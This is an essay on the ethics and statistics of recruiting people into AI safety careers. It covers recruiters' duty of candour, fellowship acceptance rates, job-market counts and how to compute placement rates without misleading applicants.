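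Saul also expects more of experts than of other people. A bartender who repeats a false rumour about infection rates to a friend is perhaps not negligent, but an official who announces it at a press conference is. Experts may even have to correct other people's misuse of their careful statements. Saul's example is Mebane, who wrote in 2006 that a statistical pattern called Benford's law was worth taking seriously as a test for election fraud. When conspiracy theorists used the law to claim that Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 election, Mebane published a new paper explaining that the figures they relied on, the first digits of precinct vote counts, were no use for detecting fraud. Similarly, a charity might publish a careful account of which skills are scarce and later find "we need more people" on a student group's poster. The charity would not have misled anyone, but it would be best placed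 to correct the poster.

A recruiter who does not know the odds should admit it. Carson writes that salespeople should be candid about what they don't know and should not pretend to answer questions that require knowledge they lack. He accepts that shop staff can't know every product and that estate agents often can't know the condition of a house. The same allowance suits a volunteer at a university group, but it suits a fellowship director much less well. The director can easily count last year's applications, and the North Carolina instruction requires reasonable care in obtaining information as well as in passing it on.

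When organisers don't know what happened to earlier students, reassuring a worried student is worse than saying nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces a woman that it is, when it is actually dangerous. Under one of Carson's definitions, he has deceived her because he caused a false belief that he did not hold himself. Not every philosopher accepts that definition, but few people would defend the man. An organiser who tells the student "you'll be fine" is behaving in much the same way.

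### The case for recruiting more people than the field can hire

Recruiters have serious reasons to want more applicants than jobs. One is that a larger pool tends to produce a better hire. If candidates' ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Employers can't identify the best candidate with certainty, but if their selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, the person they pick will on average be half as far above the mean, or about 1.25 standard deviations with 100 applicants and 1.62 with 1,000. That is roughly the difference between someone better than 89% of candidates and someone better than 95%.

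This gain is worthwhile for an important post, and larger than critics of mass applications tend to acknowledge. But it requires the extra 900 people to spend 3,600 hours on their applications, at four hours each, which is nearly two years of full-time work. The calculation also assumes that the extra applicants are as able on average as the first 100. If the most suitable people would have applied anyway, the employer gains less.

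A defender of surplus recruitment can reply that if advanced AI could kill a very large number of people, even a slight reduction in that risk may outweigh the harm to several hundred people's careers. Many philosophers don't believe that deception is always wrong, so they can't dismiss this argument on that ground. Carson, for example, rejects Kant's absolute prohibition on lying. He argues for a moral presumption against harmful deception at least as strong as the one an act-utilitarian would accept. An act-utilitarian judges each act by its consequences, so they would allow deception if its benefit were large enough to outweigh the harm.

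People also choose careers in music and academia despite long odds, and discouraging them would be patronising. Some of the effort is useful in other jobs.

These arguments support ambitious recruitment, but they don't justify leaving recruits with a false idea of their chances. A larger applicant pool requires only that people apply, and they can do that knowing the odds. Most people who start a music degree, for example, don't believe that orchestras are short of violinists. Transferable skills reduce the loss to recruits who don't find jobs, which weakens the duty to warn them, but this applies more to engineers than to field-builders.

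The losses also fall on people who have not agreed to them. The employer gets a better hire and the public benefits from any safety work that person does, while the unsuccessful applicants lose time and income. People often make sacrifices for others, but an applicant who thinks she will probably find work has not agreed to this one. Her partner and children may lose more than she does, and perhaps nobody consulted them.

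Disappointed recruits may also stop trusting the field. Interviews in 2023 with 19 people looking for jobs in effective altruism, some of them in AI safety, provide a little evidence of this. Several were not sure that the advertised jobs, or even the organisations, were real, and were suspicious when a vacancy was readvertised after hundreds of people had applied. The interviewer, who had hired people herself, thought that over-specific requirements or low pay were likelier explanations than fake jobs. The sample was small, and the complaints were about hiring rather than outreach. But a field that expects to need recruits for years has reason to worry when applicants suspect bad faith where there may be none.

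A further reply starts from the recruits' own altruism. If 50 people each have a 2% chance of getting a post in which one of them would do a great deal of good, it might be best for the world for all 50 to try. Some people would accept those odds for that reason, knowing that they probably wouldn't get the post, and a recruiter is free to ask them. But they can make that choice only if he tells them how unlikely success is. If he lets them think it is likely, he decides for them that they should make the sacrifice. Candour may still deter some people the field needs, which a later section discusses.

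### Three decisions

A second-year student has no plans for July, and a university group suggests a free introductory course. She knows little about the field, but she risks only a few weeks of reading and will return to her degree afterwards, so the group can encourage her warmly. It should tell her that the course does not guarantee a fellowship or a job, and answer honestly if she asks about her chances. It does not owe her a detailed account of the job market before the first meeting. If she would have to turn down a paid internship or needs wages to cover her rent, the organiser should discuss the odds with her before she commits. He should also discuss them when she starts choosing a master's degree because of the course.

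An engineer with two children tells an adviser that she intends to resign from her salaried job next month and apply for fellowships full time. She is relying on him, he knows far more than she does about selection, and she may not be able to get her job back. He should therefore tell her the odds before she asks, along with how long people like her usually search and what he doesn't know. Telling her that the field is competitive is less useful than saying, for example, "I advised ten people in your position last year. Two have found paid work, four are still looking, and I've lost touch with the rest."

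Carson's rule against steering people towards harm also means that the adviser should not urge her to resign unless he has good reason to think she can afford a long search. If he has no such reason, he should mention cheaper ways to test her prospects, such as a part-time course or applications sent while she is still employed. But he should not make the decision for her, because she knows her savings and her family better than he does. If she understands the odds and still wants to resign, he can help her do it well.

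**A professional asked to relocate.** A research organisation in London offers a one-year post to a government lawyer in Toronto. Acceptance rates no longer matter to her, but she needs to know what will happen after the year ends. That depends partly on the organisation's own plans, so Scanlon's principle applies directly. If its director says that people "usually stay on", he should add how many did, whether the organisation already has the money for a second year, and whether her right to remain in Britain depends on the post. He should tell her this before she gives up her flat or her partner resigns.

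The director would do something worse if he lured her to London with the prospect of a permanent job he had no intention of offering, when he could foresee that she would lose heavily by moving. A second principle of Scanlon's, against manipulation, rules this out. If he is honest at the start and a donor later withdraws, he has not deceived her, but he should tell her as soon as he knows, while she still has time to look for another job.

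### The shared minimum and the disagreement

A recruiter could accept most of these views and still agree to the following duties:

- Say only what you believe, and find out what you reasonably can before asking others to rely on it.
- Don't use a true statement to give someone a false idea of her prospects. If you notice that she has drawn the wrong conclusion from your words, correct it.
- Answer direct questions about the odds fully, and admit what you don't know.
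- Give the odds unprompted before you encourage a step that would be costly and hard to reverse.
- Don't steer anyone towards a step that you have reason to think will harm her.

The views differ on whether a large benefit to others can justify leaving someone mistaken. If deception is wrong because it harms people, as Carson's argument mostly assumes, a recruiter may in principle weigh the engineer's lost year against the good that a larger pool would do. Mahon complains that Carson gives little consideration to the possibility that a lie is wrong because it manipulates a person or violates her autonomy. Someone who takes that view will object even if the engineer finds a job and never regrets her decision, because the recruiter had no right to make it for her.

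A recruiter who thinks high stakes can outweigh the duty to be candid must also show that candour would drive away people the field needs, and that losing them would do more harm than he does to everyone he leaves with a false impression.

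## Describing a job market that has both shortages and a surplus of applicants

Employers complain that they can't find suitable people, and some leave posts empty for months, while applicants complain that they can't find jobs. Several people pointed out this mismatch in *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* (2026), the interview study described earlier.

Employers can be right that there is a shortage while applicants are right that there is a surplus, because employers are counting the people who could do the job and applicants are counting everyone who wants it. If 400 people apply to manage a research team and only three have managed one before, the employer has few candidates to choose from, and nearly 400 people still get rejected.

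### Too few people to supervise the rest

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He concluded that technical organisations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. More funding does not quickly fix this shortage, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of mentoring falls.

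Suppose an institute has four senior researchers and each can supervise three juniors. Once it has twelve juniors, a thirteenth would take attention from the others, however talented she is. A fifth senior researcher would make room for three more. The institute can therefore truthfully tell a senior candidate that it badly needs her while telling a junior candidate that it has no room. The shortage of senior researchers tends to last, because juniors rarely become supervisors unless somebody supervises them first.

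Employers in this position want people who can work almost alone from the start. They rely on trusted researchers' recommendations to identify such people, and Teichman's interviewees found these recommendations more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. An excellent newcomer may know nobody who can vouch for her. Fellowships help because a mentor watches each fellow work, although some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

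Applicants face other obstacles besides supervision. Some large organisations had room for more staff but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits. AI companies often fill the jobs that build safety research into products with engineers they already employ, because those engineers know the company's systems. An outside applicant gets the same rejection in each case, so she can't tell which obstacle caused it.

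### Rare combinations

Generalists are scarce for a different reason. Field-builders who run a residency for generalists report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer who meet the core requirements, even when hundreds apply. Those requirements are general competence, strong commitment to the mission, and good knowledge of AI safety. If a quarter of 400 applicants had the competence, half had the commitment and a tenth had the knowledge, and these qualities were unrelated, only five people would have all three.

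The same field-builders anticipated the objection that some of those hundreds must be able to do the work, and replied that it depends on the post. In their view, an experienced accountant, lawyer or HR manager can do well without knowing much about AI safety, but a programme manager needs to understand the field well enough to notice opportunities an outsider would miss.

That answer holds only if outsiders take a long time to learn. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026), based on eight interviews, reports that several participants thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests a week of reading and a weekend workshop. A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation was sceptical, and thought it would take a great deal of individual mentoring.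 Neither side offers measurements. If experienced outsiders can learn quickly, employers could end much of the shortage by hiring and training them, and recruiters should describe it as a shortage of people whom employers currently recognise as suitable.

Some evidence supports that description. In the eight interviews, personal connections were the most common way to hire generalists, and managers who had spent their careers in the field had trouble judging experience in government or consulting. A reader who runs a career bootcamp was surprised that experienced people were scarce, because the bootcamp had many experienced people who wanted to enter AI safety. The leader of one small research organisation reported no serious shortage, having recently filled an operations post through a referral.

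Employers may also believe that the people they want never applied, so they can have many applicants and still say they are looking for people. *Building a high talent density organization*, a set of hiring recommendations for the AI safety organisation SaferAI, warns that advertising a post and waiting is unlikely to produce the best candidates, and urges staff to seek them out.

### Selection that misses good people

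Some applicants fail because employers and fellowships cannot judge them accurately. MATS (2026) compared fellows' application data with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. Scores on a coding test helped predict who would get a place but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings of fellows' work.

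These figures probably understate how well selection works. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, so the comparison leaves out the weakest applicants, who are the easiest to spot. MATS scored everyone in its summer 2026 round, and mentors later ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of those who reached the final stage. Application forms seem to work decently for ruling out people with little chance but poorly for choosing between people who might do well.

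Many good candidates therefore miss out for reasons that have little to do with ability. In the same round, mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) uses the term "near misses" for people who would have suited a programme that had no room for them. A description of the market that implies rejected applicants weren't good enough would be wrong about many of these people.

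### Who reports the shortage

Most of this evidence comes from organisations that would benefit if donors and newcomers believed it. MATS, which runs a training programme, ended its account of Teichman's interviews by asking for donations. One of its recommendations was that mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow, which would make a fellowship more valuable to job seekers. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers want people who can lead work independently and who care about AI risk. BlueDot then names a lack of context as the biggest barrier for capable people and advertises its own course as the remedy. The field-builders who reported so few qualified generalists were announcing their new residency at the time.

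MATS's interest in these conclusions doesn't make them false. Teichman's main finding, that employers have too many junior researchers to supervise, is awkward for MATS, which produces junior researchers and gains nothing by announcing it. I would be more cautious about the proposed remedies, which nearly always involve more or better training programmes.

There is also less evidence than the number of articles about talent needs suggests. Teichman described his work as a synthesis of impressions and did fewer interviews about governance than about technical research. Other field-builders have since drawn heavily on material from MATS, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

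### Acceptance rates and their denominators

MATS has the best record of how competition has changed. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate includes the many applicants who dropped out during the long application process. MATS accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage that year.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 reached the final stage and 126 received offers. The offers went to 5.7% of all applicants and 16% of finalists. A recruiter who quoted only the 16% would be accurately describing the odds for people who had already passed most of the selection. It is also unclear whether entry became easier after 2025, because MATS reorganised its selection process and may have counted applicants differently.

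Figures for separate tracks need even more care because applicants could choose several. In 2026, 445 people expressed interest in policy and strategy, and 17 of them (3.8%) received offers, but some of those offers may have been for other tracks. The offers listed for the five tracks add up to 186, although MATS made only 126.

Other fellowships are at least as selective. Pivotal tells prospective applicants that programmes like its own accept between 1% and 5% of applicants, and that it typically accepts around 3%. Many programmes accept a smaller share than that. Yet field-builders expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, which is a large number for the size of the field.

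An acceptance rate is a base rate, the average chance of success across all applicants before anything is known about the individual. Pivotal reasonably advises readers not to give it too much weight when deciding whether to apply. Applying for one fellowship takes a few hours, so a 3% chance may be worth it. But someone deciding whether to resign from her job needs to know her chance of getting any suitable place within a year, and she can't work that out from a single programme's acceptance rate.

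Applicant counts can make a job-seeker's chance of finding work look much too small. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, someone who had applied for about 25 effective altruist roles, not all in AI safety, reported hundreds of candidates for each and over 1,200 for one. Many of these candidates must have applied for several of the roles. If 100 vacancies each attract 400 applications, the chance per application is 0.25%. But if each job-seeker applies for 20 of the posts, there are only 2,000 job-seekers, and 5% of them will get a job. That is still discouraging, but it is twenty times the first figure. Recruiters who quote applications per post should explain the difference.

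### How many jobs there are

Nobody appears to publish how many people AI safety organisations hire each year, so recruiters can only gauge hiring roughly from job advertisements and estimates of headcount.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) has the largest count of vacancies. It covers every AI safety and security post on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026, about 1,200 a year. The board's staff label each post with the main skills it requires, and many posts have more than one label.

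| Skill | Posts in three years | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 21% |
| Operations | 702 | 19% |
| Information security | 683 | 19% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |
| Outreach | 253 | 7% |

The research posts come to roughly 520 a year, so 2,000 to 2,500 new fellows would mean four or five for each post. This comparison is crude. Some fellows are students who will return to their degrees, and *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that over 10% go on to another fellowship. Those who do look for jobs must compete with people who never did a fellowship, and many of the posts require more experience than fellows have. Żurek warns that employers fill many jobs without advertising them, that some advertisements cover several hires, and that others repeat an earlier one. A three-year average also hides growth. 80,000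 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the board listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, although its staff had also become better at finding them.

Headcount growth gives a gloomier estimate. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 300 in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, a net gain of 100 a year. A commenter thought the analysis significantly underestimated the field because it missed dozens of organisations, and the net gain also excludes people hired to replace those who leave. Even if there were five times as many openings, though, there would still be several new fellows for each.

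The 80,000 Hours headhunting service ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter of 2026, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates. Since 2025 it has helped to place more than 40 people. These figures don't give a success rate, because some of the searches may yet succeed and employers may have filled other posts themselves. They do show that many organisations want help finding people even though thousands are already available.

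Very few advertised jobs are clearly open to beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected all 69 vacancies that eight AI safety organisations listed on their own hiring systems on 17 June 2026. Only 6% had a title such as "intern" or "fellow" or asked for no more than two years' experience, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The remaining 48% did not make their level clear, and a beginner might be able to get some of them. The sample is small and leaves out most employers, but it is one of the few counts that have a known date and that recruiters can check.

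An earlier result from 80,000 Hours seems to conflict with this. In March 2025, it reported that most jobs on its board were for "junior" and mid-career people, with fewer for senior and entry-level people, but it defined "junior" as one to four years of experience. A student who hears that most jobs are junior or mid-career will probably think many are open to her, so recruiters should state the level in years of experience or describe what applicants must already be able to do.

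### Prospects by role

Junior researchers face the worst ratio of applicants to places, because most fellowships prepare people for the same kind of job. Employers do want some of them. According to MATS, technical organisations strongly prefer people who can quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. But an employer with dozens of qualified applicants will often choose one who has already done this work elsewhere.

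Prospects are much better for a researcher who can choose promising questions, plan a project and supervise others. Research managers are particularly hard to find, and a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. Long experience in another profession may not be enough. A software engineer with 15 years of experience may have managed large teams but have no evidence that she can judge a research idea. Employers could therefore consider her senior for an engineering post but a beginner for a research one.

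MATS found that policy employers most often lacked candidates with direct experience of government, because applicants with strong technical knowledge did not understand how institutions make decisions. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists policy experience among the hardest things to find, along with Mandarin and European citizenship combined with knowledge of AI. One to three years of policy experience could be enough. Prospects depend heavily on where someone can work, since many jobs are in Washington or Brussels and some require citizenship or a security clearance. They can also depend on a single employer, as 215 of the 386 public-sector posts that Żurek identified were at the UK's AI Security Institute.

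In operations, a newcomer's chances depend on seniority and on whether the job requires knowledge of AI safety. Barnes's respondents named chiefs of staff, who help run an organisation for its leader, as especially hard to find. Beginners have few ways to gain experience, because only about seven fellowships, with around 300 places in 2026, train people for work other than research, and employers are reluctant to give important administrative work to someone untested.

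Security is the clearest case of demand outside research. Żurek found that 49% of posts at AI companies called for information security skills, compared with 37% for research, and few AI safety programmes teach security skills. An experienced security engineer may therefore have better prospects than someone who has just finished a research fellowship. She should know that the demand is concentrated in AI companies, where some people who worry about AI do not want to work, and that it may change as AI systems take over more security work.

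Grantmaking shows that a field can be short of people and still offer few jobs. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide award grants for AI safety, and they report that they lack the time to consider many promising projects. One more capable grantmaker might be extremely valuable. But when Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, which is very fast hiring, it created only six posts. Relevant experience does not guarantee an offer either. In a comment on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026), a mid-career employee of another grantmaking organisation said that Coefficient Giving had rejected them, and blamed a lack of visible experience in AI safety. Some other grantmakers, by contrast, got their first full-time job in the field soon after graduate school.

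Barnes concluded from his survey of 38 leaders that people often need only initiative and a willingness to learn, not ten years' experience or a rare skill. Several leaders said that a short course or fellowship could teach people enough about AI safety for jobs outside technical research. The leaders were describing what can be enough to get hired, so recruiters who repeat their advice should make clear that it doesn't show how many people with those qualifications succeed.

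### Why the description needs a date

A student who heard in 2022 that MATS accepted a third of its applicants, and who then spent three years preparing, would have faced an acceptance rate of 4.3%. The figure she heard was accurate at the time but out of date when she applied.

AI is changing the work as well as the competition for jobs. Employers told MATS that AI agents were beginning to build whole software features without help. Experienced engineers got more out of these tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the routine experiments.

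Employers' forecasts may be wrong. A reader asked how well an earlier MATS report, from 2024, had held up and was told that nobody had formally checked. But the forecasts matter to anyone planning a long period of study. A student who began a two-year master's degree in autumn 2026 will look for work in 2028, during the period when employers expected demand for junior technical staff to fall.

On the other hand, if Anthropic sells shares to the public, some of its employees may have far more money to donate, and donors could fund many new jobs. The field could still hire only as fast as it could absorb new people. The supply of candidates is also growing, since MATS has moved to three fellowships a year. Recruiters should date their figures and remove them when they are too old to rely on, but they don't have to predict which change will matter most.

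### Rewriting "we need more people"

A useful statement about demand names the role, the level, the number of openings and the date. An employer can supply all four. With invented figures, it might write:

> "In October 2026 we are hiring two research managers. Applicants must already have supervised researchers. Last time, 14 of the 310 applicants had that experience, and we hired one. We have no openings for junior researchers and don't expect any before next summer."

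A strong research manager will probably find this more attractive than a general appeal because she can see that she would be one of 14 rather than one of 310. A recent graduate can stop reading after the second sentence.

Fellowships can do the same with figures they already have. Instead of "talent-constrained", MATS could have used its own interviews and application data to write:

> "In late 2025, employers told us that technical AI safety organisations had many junior applicants but were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. For our summer 2026 fellowship, 2,203 people applied and we made 126 offers."

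Course providers and student groups have no vacancies of their own to count, so they have to borrow a number or admit that they lack one. They could write that eight AI safety organisations were advertising 69 jobs on 17 June 2026, about four of them clearly open to beginners. For the field as a whole, the number of openings is unknown, and a short notice can include that fact:

> As of October 2026, AI safety organisations report a shortage of people who can lead research or manage others, though nobody has counted the openings. Many fellowships for new researchers accept about 3% of applicants or fewer.

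A recruiter who is describing the problem rather than vacancies can also make that clear by saying, "We think many more people should be working on this than are currently paid to."

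## Calculating a placement rate that does not mislead

When a fellowship advertises that "80% of our alumni work in AI safety," the figure depends on which alumni it included, which activities it counted as AI safety work, when it checked, and what it assumed about people who never replied. Each of these choices can change the figure by tens of percentage points, even if nobody makes a mistake, so the figure may not tell an applicant how likely she is to find work if she gets in.

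Few programmes explain the choices behind their figures. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to the field, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only two printed caveats beside the headline figure. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began, so all 17 could choose flattering ones later.

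### Who is in the denominator

The denominator of a placement rate can be everyone who started the programme, everyone who finished it, everyone who looked for a job, or everyone who answered a survey. The rate usually rises as this group shrinks, because the people left out are less likely to have jobs.

A 2024 MATS survey shows how much a placement rate depends on who is counted. It covered the first four MATS programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people answered. They were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 in all. About 39 of the 72 had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, which would be 25 people if all 39 gave details. That is 35% of those who answered the survey and 16% of all alumni. The 16% understates success, since some alumni never applied for jobs and others may have found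 one without answering the survey. But a recruiter who quoted only the 64% would give a very different impression.

A placement rate meant for people deciding whether to join should count everyone who started the course, since applicants can't know in advance whether they will finish. Suppose 100 people begin a course, 60 graduate, and 15 of the graduates find relevant jobs. The provider can advertise a rate of 25% among graduates, but the average person who enrols has a 15% chance of finding one. The provider should keep people who aren't looking for work, such as students returning to a degree, in the denominator and report them separately in the results.

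A programme should also separately count participants who already worked in AI safety when they applied. They will probably still work in the field afterwards, and a newcomer learns nothing about her own prospects from that.

The group that a placement rate covers can also change by accident when somebody shortens a sentence. In autumn 2025, MATS advertised that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its advertisement for summer 2026 mentioned 446 fellows and then stated that about 80% "of alumni" worked in the field, so a reader would infer that about 357 people did. But the 446 almost certainly included people who had finished in 2025, and MATS's mailing-list notice about the same round still limited the 80% to earlier graduates. The omission matters to applicants because recent graduates have had less time to find a job and have looked for one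 in the market that applicants are about to enter.

### What counts as a job in AI safety

In 2024, 36 MATS scholars stayed on for a four-month extension after the main programme. About five months after it ended, MATS followed up with them, and 18 replied. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had not found employment. Only one was working at a technical safety organisation. The placement rate for these 18 is therefore 6% if only a job at such an organisation counts, 61% if any full-time safety work counts, and 83% if part-time work counts too.

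Much of the gap comes from independent research, which six of the 18 were doing. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents worked on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), but that figure combines 35 people who were "working/interning" with 21 who did research independently. A researcher with a year's grant has an income and some security, while another may be living on savings and describe herself as an independent researcher because no one has hired her. One alumnus told MATS that they had spent years applying for any AI safety post that fitted their constraints, and that they found short-term grants too stressful. A programme should report independent researchers separately and state how many have funding.

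Unpaid work should also have its own line. A definition that accepted any work on AI safety would count Marais, the web designer who put volunteering ahead of her paid work for six months, as placed, though she probably would not have described herself as placed.

A place on another fellowship is harder to classify, because it is paid and full time but ends after a few months. It isn't a placement. If fellowships counted these places as jobs, two programmes that exchanged all their graduates could each advertise a rate of 100% although no employer had hired anyone. Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships, and found that 72 of them (11%) had gone on to another one. The share was 20% for ERA, 15% for Pivotal and 7% for MATS. Some people defend this by comparing it to a student who does several internships before choosing an employer, and the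 comparison is fair for many fellows.

People in the field disagree most about jobs at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Many safety researchers work there, but some people think that taking any job at such a company brings the danger closer. In the 2024 survey, alumni on these companies' safety teams generally chose the category for alignment work, and a few also chose the one for capabilities, which is work that makes AI systems more powerful. When a reader asked MATS for a separate figure for these companies, MATS replied that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the people in his dataset worked at frontier laboratories outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. A programme can avoid having to settle the dispute by giving one number for safety teams at these companies and another for other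 jobs there, so that readers can count the ones they accept.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni in his dataset were still working in AI safety. This is the broadest figure anyone has produced, since it covers several programmes, but he asked readers to treat it as a rough indication. He worked quickly, relied partly on AI tools, and had no formal definition of AI safety work. With a strict definition, the figure for the same profiles might be much lower.

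A good headline placement rate counts only jobs with a contract of at least six months, in which AI safety is the main duty and someone other than the programme pays the salary. It shows people who depend on a salary what share of participants found such a job. Because it leaves out valuable work, including most doctorates, the other categories should appear underneath.

### When to count

Few people have a job on the last day of a fellowship, so a programme that checks then will understate its results. Checking a few months later may overstate them if people on a funded extension count as placed. MATS reported in 2025 that 75 of the 98 researchers in its latest programme were continuing into a six-month extension. If it had checked three months after the main programme, it could have recorded at least 77% as working on AI safety, even though most of them would still have been on MATS's own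 programme.

The 18 scholars in the follow-up had finished their extension, so their results are more informative about the job market. Most had wanted to join a frontier laboratory, but MATS found no clear case of one who had done so. It treated the three unemployed scholars as partly its own failure and proposed more career coaching. Publishing this was candid, but with so few respondents, one more scholar without a job would have raised the unemployment rate from 17% to 22%.

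A programme should choose when to count placements before it sees the results, and use the same intervals for every cohort. Six months after the programme ends is a sensible first count, because many people's savings would not last much longer. A second count at eighteen months allows for slow hiring and shows whether people stayed. Thomas-Walters also proposes eighteen months, but she counts from the admission decision.

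Many published placement rates are not measured at a fixed interval after the programme ends. LASR Labs, which runs a research programme, states in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". That wording would count someone who took a six-month AI safety contract in 2024 and then returned to software engineering.

Figures that combine all alumni since a programme began have a different weakness, because they mix people who looked for work in very different markets. MATS's rate fell from 80% for alumni from before 2025 to 75% for alumni from before 2026. If two thirds of the larger group had finished before 2025 and 80% of them still worked in the field, the rate among 2025 graduates would be 65%. But the drop could also come from rounding, a new method, or older alumni leaving the field, and an applicant can't tell which unless MATS publishes the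 rate for each cohort.

### People who do not answer

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. An alumna with a new job at a well-known institute may enjoy telling her old programme, while someone who gave up and went back to his previous career may ignore the email. The bias could also run the other way if people with good jobs are too busy to reply. A programme can't tell the direction from the answers alone, but it can calculate the lowest and highest placement rates consistent with them.

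Let N be the number of participants, R the number who answered, and P the number of respondents who had a placement. If nobody who did not answer had a placement, the rate is P ÷ N, the lowest possible. If all of them did, it is (P + N − R) ÷ N, the highest possible. The difference between the two rates is the share of participants who did not answer.

In the 2024 MATS survey, 72 of about 157 alumni responded (R and N), and 56 of those 72, or 78%, worked on alignment (P). If none of the 85 alumni who did not respond worked on alignment, the rate for all alumni was 36%. If all of them did, it was 90%. Neither extreme is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the rate was about 57%. For employment and internships alone, the limits are 22% and 76%. MATS reported the 46% response rate in the opening paragraph, so readers could work out these limits,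 but someone who sees only "78%" in an advertisement cannot.

MATS's claim of 80% for alumni from before 2025 falls within the range of 36% to 90%, so the survey neither confirms nor refutes it. MATS may well have used a better method than a survey. It said in 2024 that it was looking up where its alumni worked, since that is usually public, but it doesn't explain in its advertisements how it reached the 80%.

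MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 answers. The online write-up of the results needs careful handling because it belongs to a set of analyses, dated 10 May 2026, with no named author or publisher. Somebody at MATS or working for it presumably wrote them, since they draw on internal MATS data and recommend changes to how MATS selects fellows.

The write-up's summary is inconsistent with its table. According to the summary, "50–80%+" of respondents in the various cohorts worked at AI safety organisations. The table, which covers 106 people, gives between 83% and 100% for every cohort and about 95% overall. It also puts about 81% of the same people at frontier laboratories. For both figures to be right, at least 81 of the 106 would have to be in both columns, and every respondent in the newest cohort would have to work at a frontier laboratory. This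 is hard to believe when so few of the earlier scholars who aimed for those companies got in. Most likely, the software misclassified employers. Missing answers can't explain the high figures, because the analysis treated blanks as "no", which would lower them.

The summary also wrongly ranks connections and a stronger CV above skills among the things alumni valued. The table lists skills first, with 32 mentions. The summary may be based on an earlier version of the results. Recruiters should not quote either employment figure until somebody corrects the page.

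The author warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the survey as an upper bound on MATS's impact. That is a judgement about the direction of the bias, and the response rate alone allows a much wider range. If the survey went to all of the roughly 446 alumni, 28% answered. Even if every respondent worked in AI safety, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 100%, depending on how many of the other alumni do.

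Clay's 80% has a similar gap, although he didn't use a survey. He could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he thought they were between a third and a half of all alumni. If they were half, the rate for all alumni is between 40% and 90%. People who have left the field have less reason to keep an AI safety fellowship on their profile, so the missing half probably did worse.

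The best remedy is to look up the people who didn't respond. Suppose MATS had searched for the 85 alumni who didn't respond in 2024, traced 60 of them, and found 30 working on alignment. The possible range for the placement rate would have narrowed from 36–90% to 55–71%. At ten minutes a person, the search would have taken about two days. The programme should list anyone it still can't find as "not traced" and keep them in the denominator.

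### What would have happened anyway

Even an accurate placement rate doesn't measure how much a programme would help a newcomer. That depends on the programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between how its participants fared and how they would have fared without it. A fellowship that selects very able and determined people could have a high placement rate even if it taught them nothing.

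BlueDot's early course is the best worked example in the field. In 2022, the people who went on to run BlueDot accepted 342 people onto a course on AI alignment. They judged from the application forms that 18 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched for every participant online, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety more or less full time. BlueDot gave this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

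The number working in the field had therefore risen by 105. Of these, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied and had tentative plans to enter the field. BlueDot thought the course had helped them find good jobs sooner. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot credited the course with their change of direction. The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total, so the apparent cost per success also depends on which figure is used.

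| People counted | Number | Share of 342 | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 36% | £1,200 |
| Working in it in 2024 but not in 2022 | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| Credited to the course | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |

The 6% estimate could be too high or too low. BlueDot said that "most of the 20" would not otherwise have entered the field, but its conclusion counted all 20. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, so some of these people might have become interested in AI safety without any course. On the other hand, some of the 85 with tentative plans might never have carried them out. According to Thomas-Walters, Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that people take a course because they are already interested in its subject, so the provider can never know which later steps it caused.

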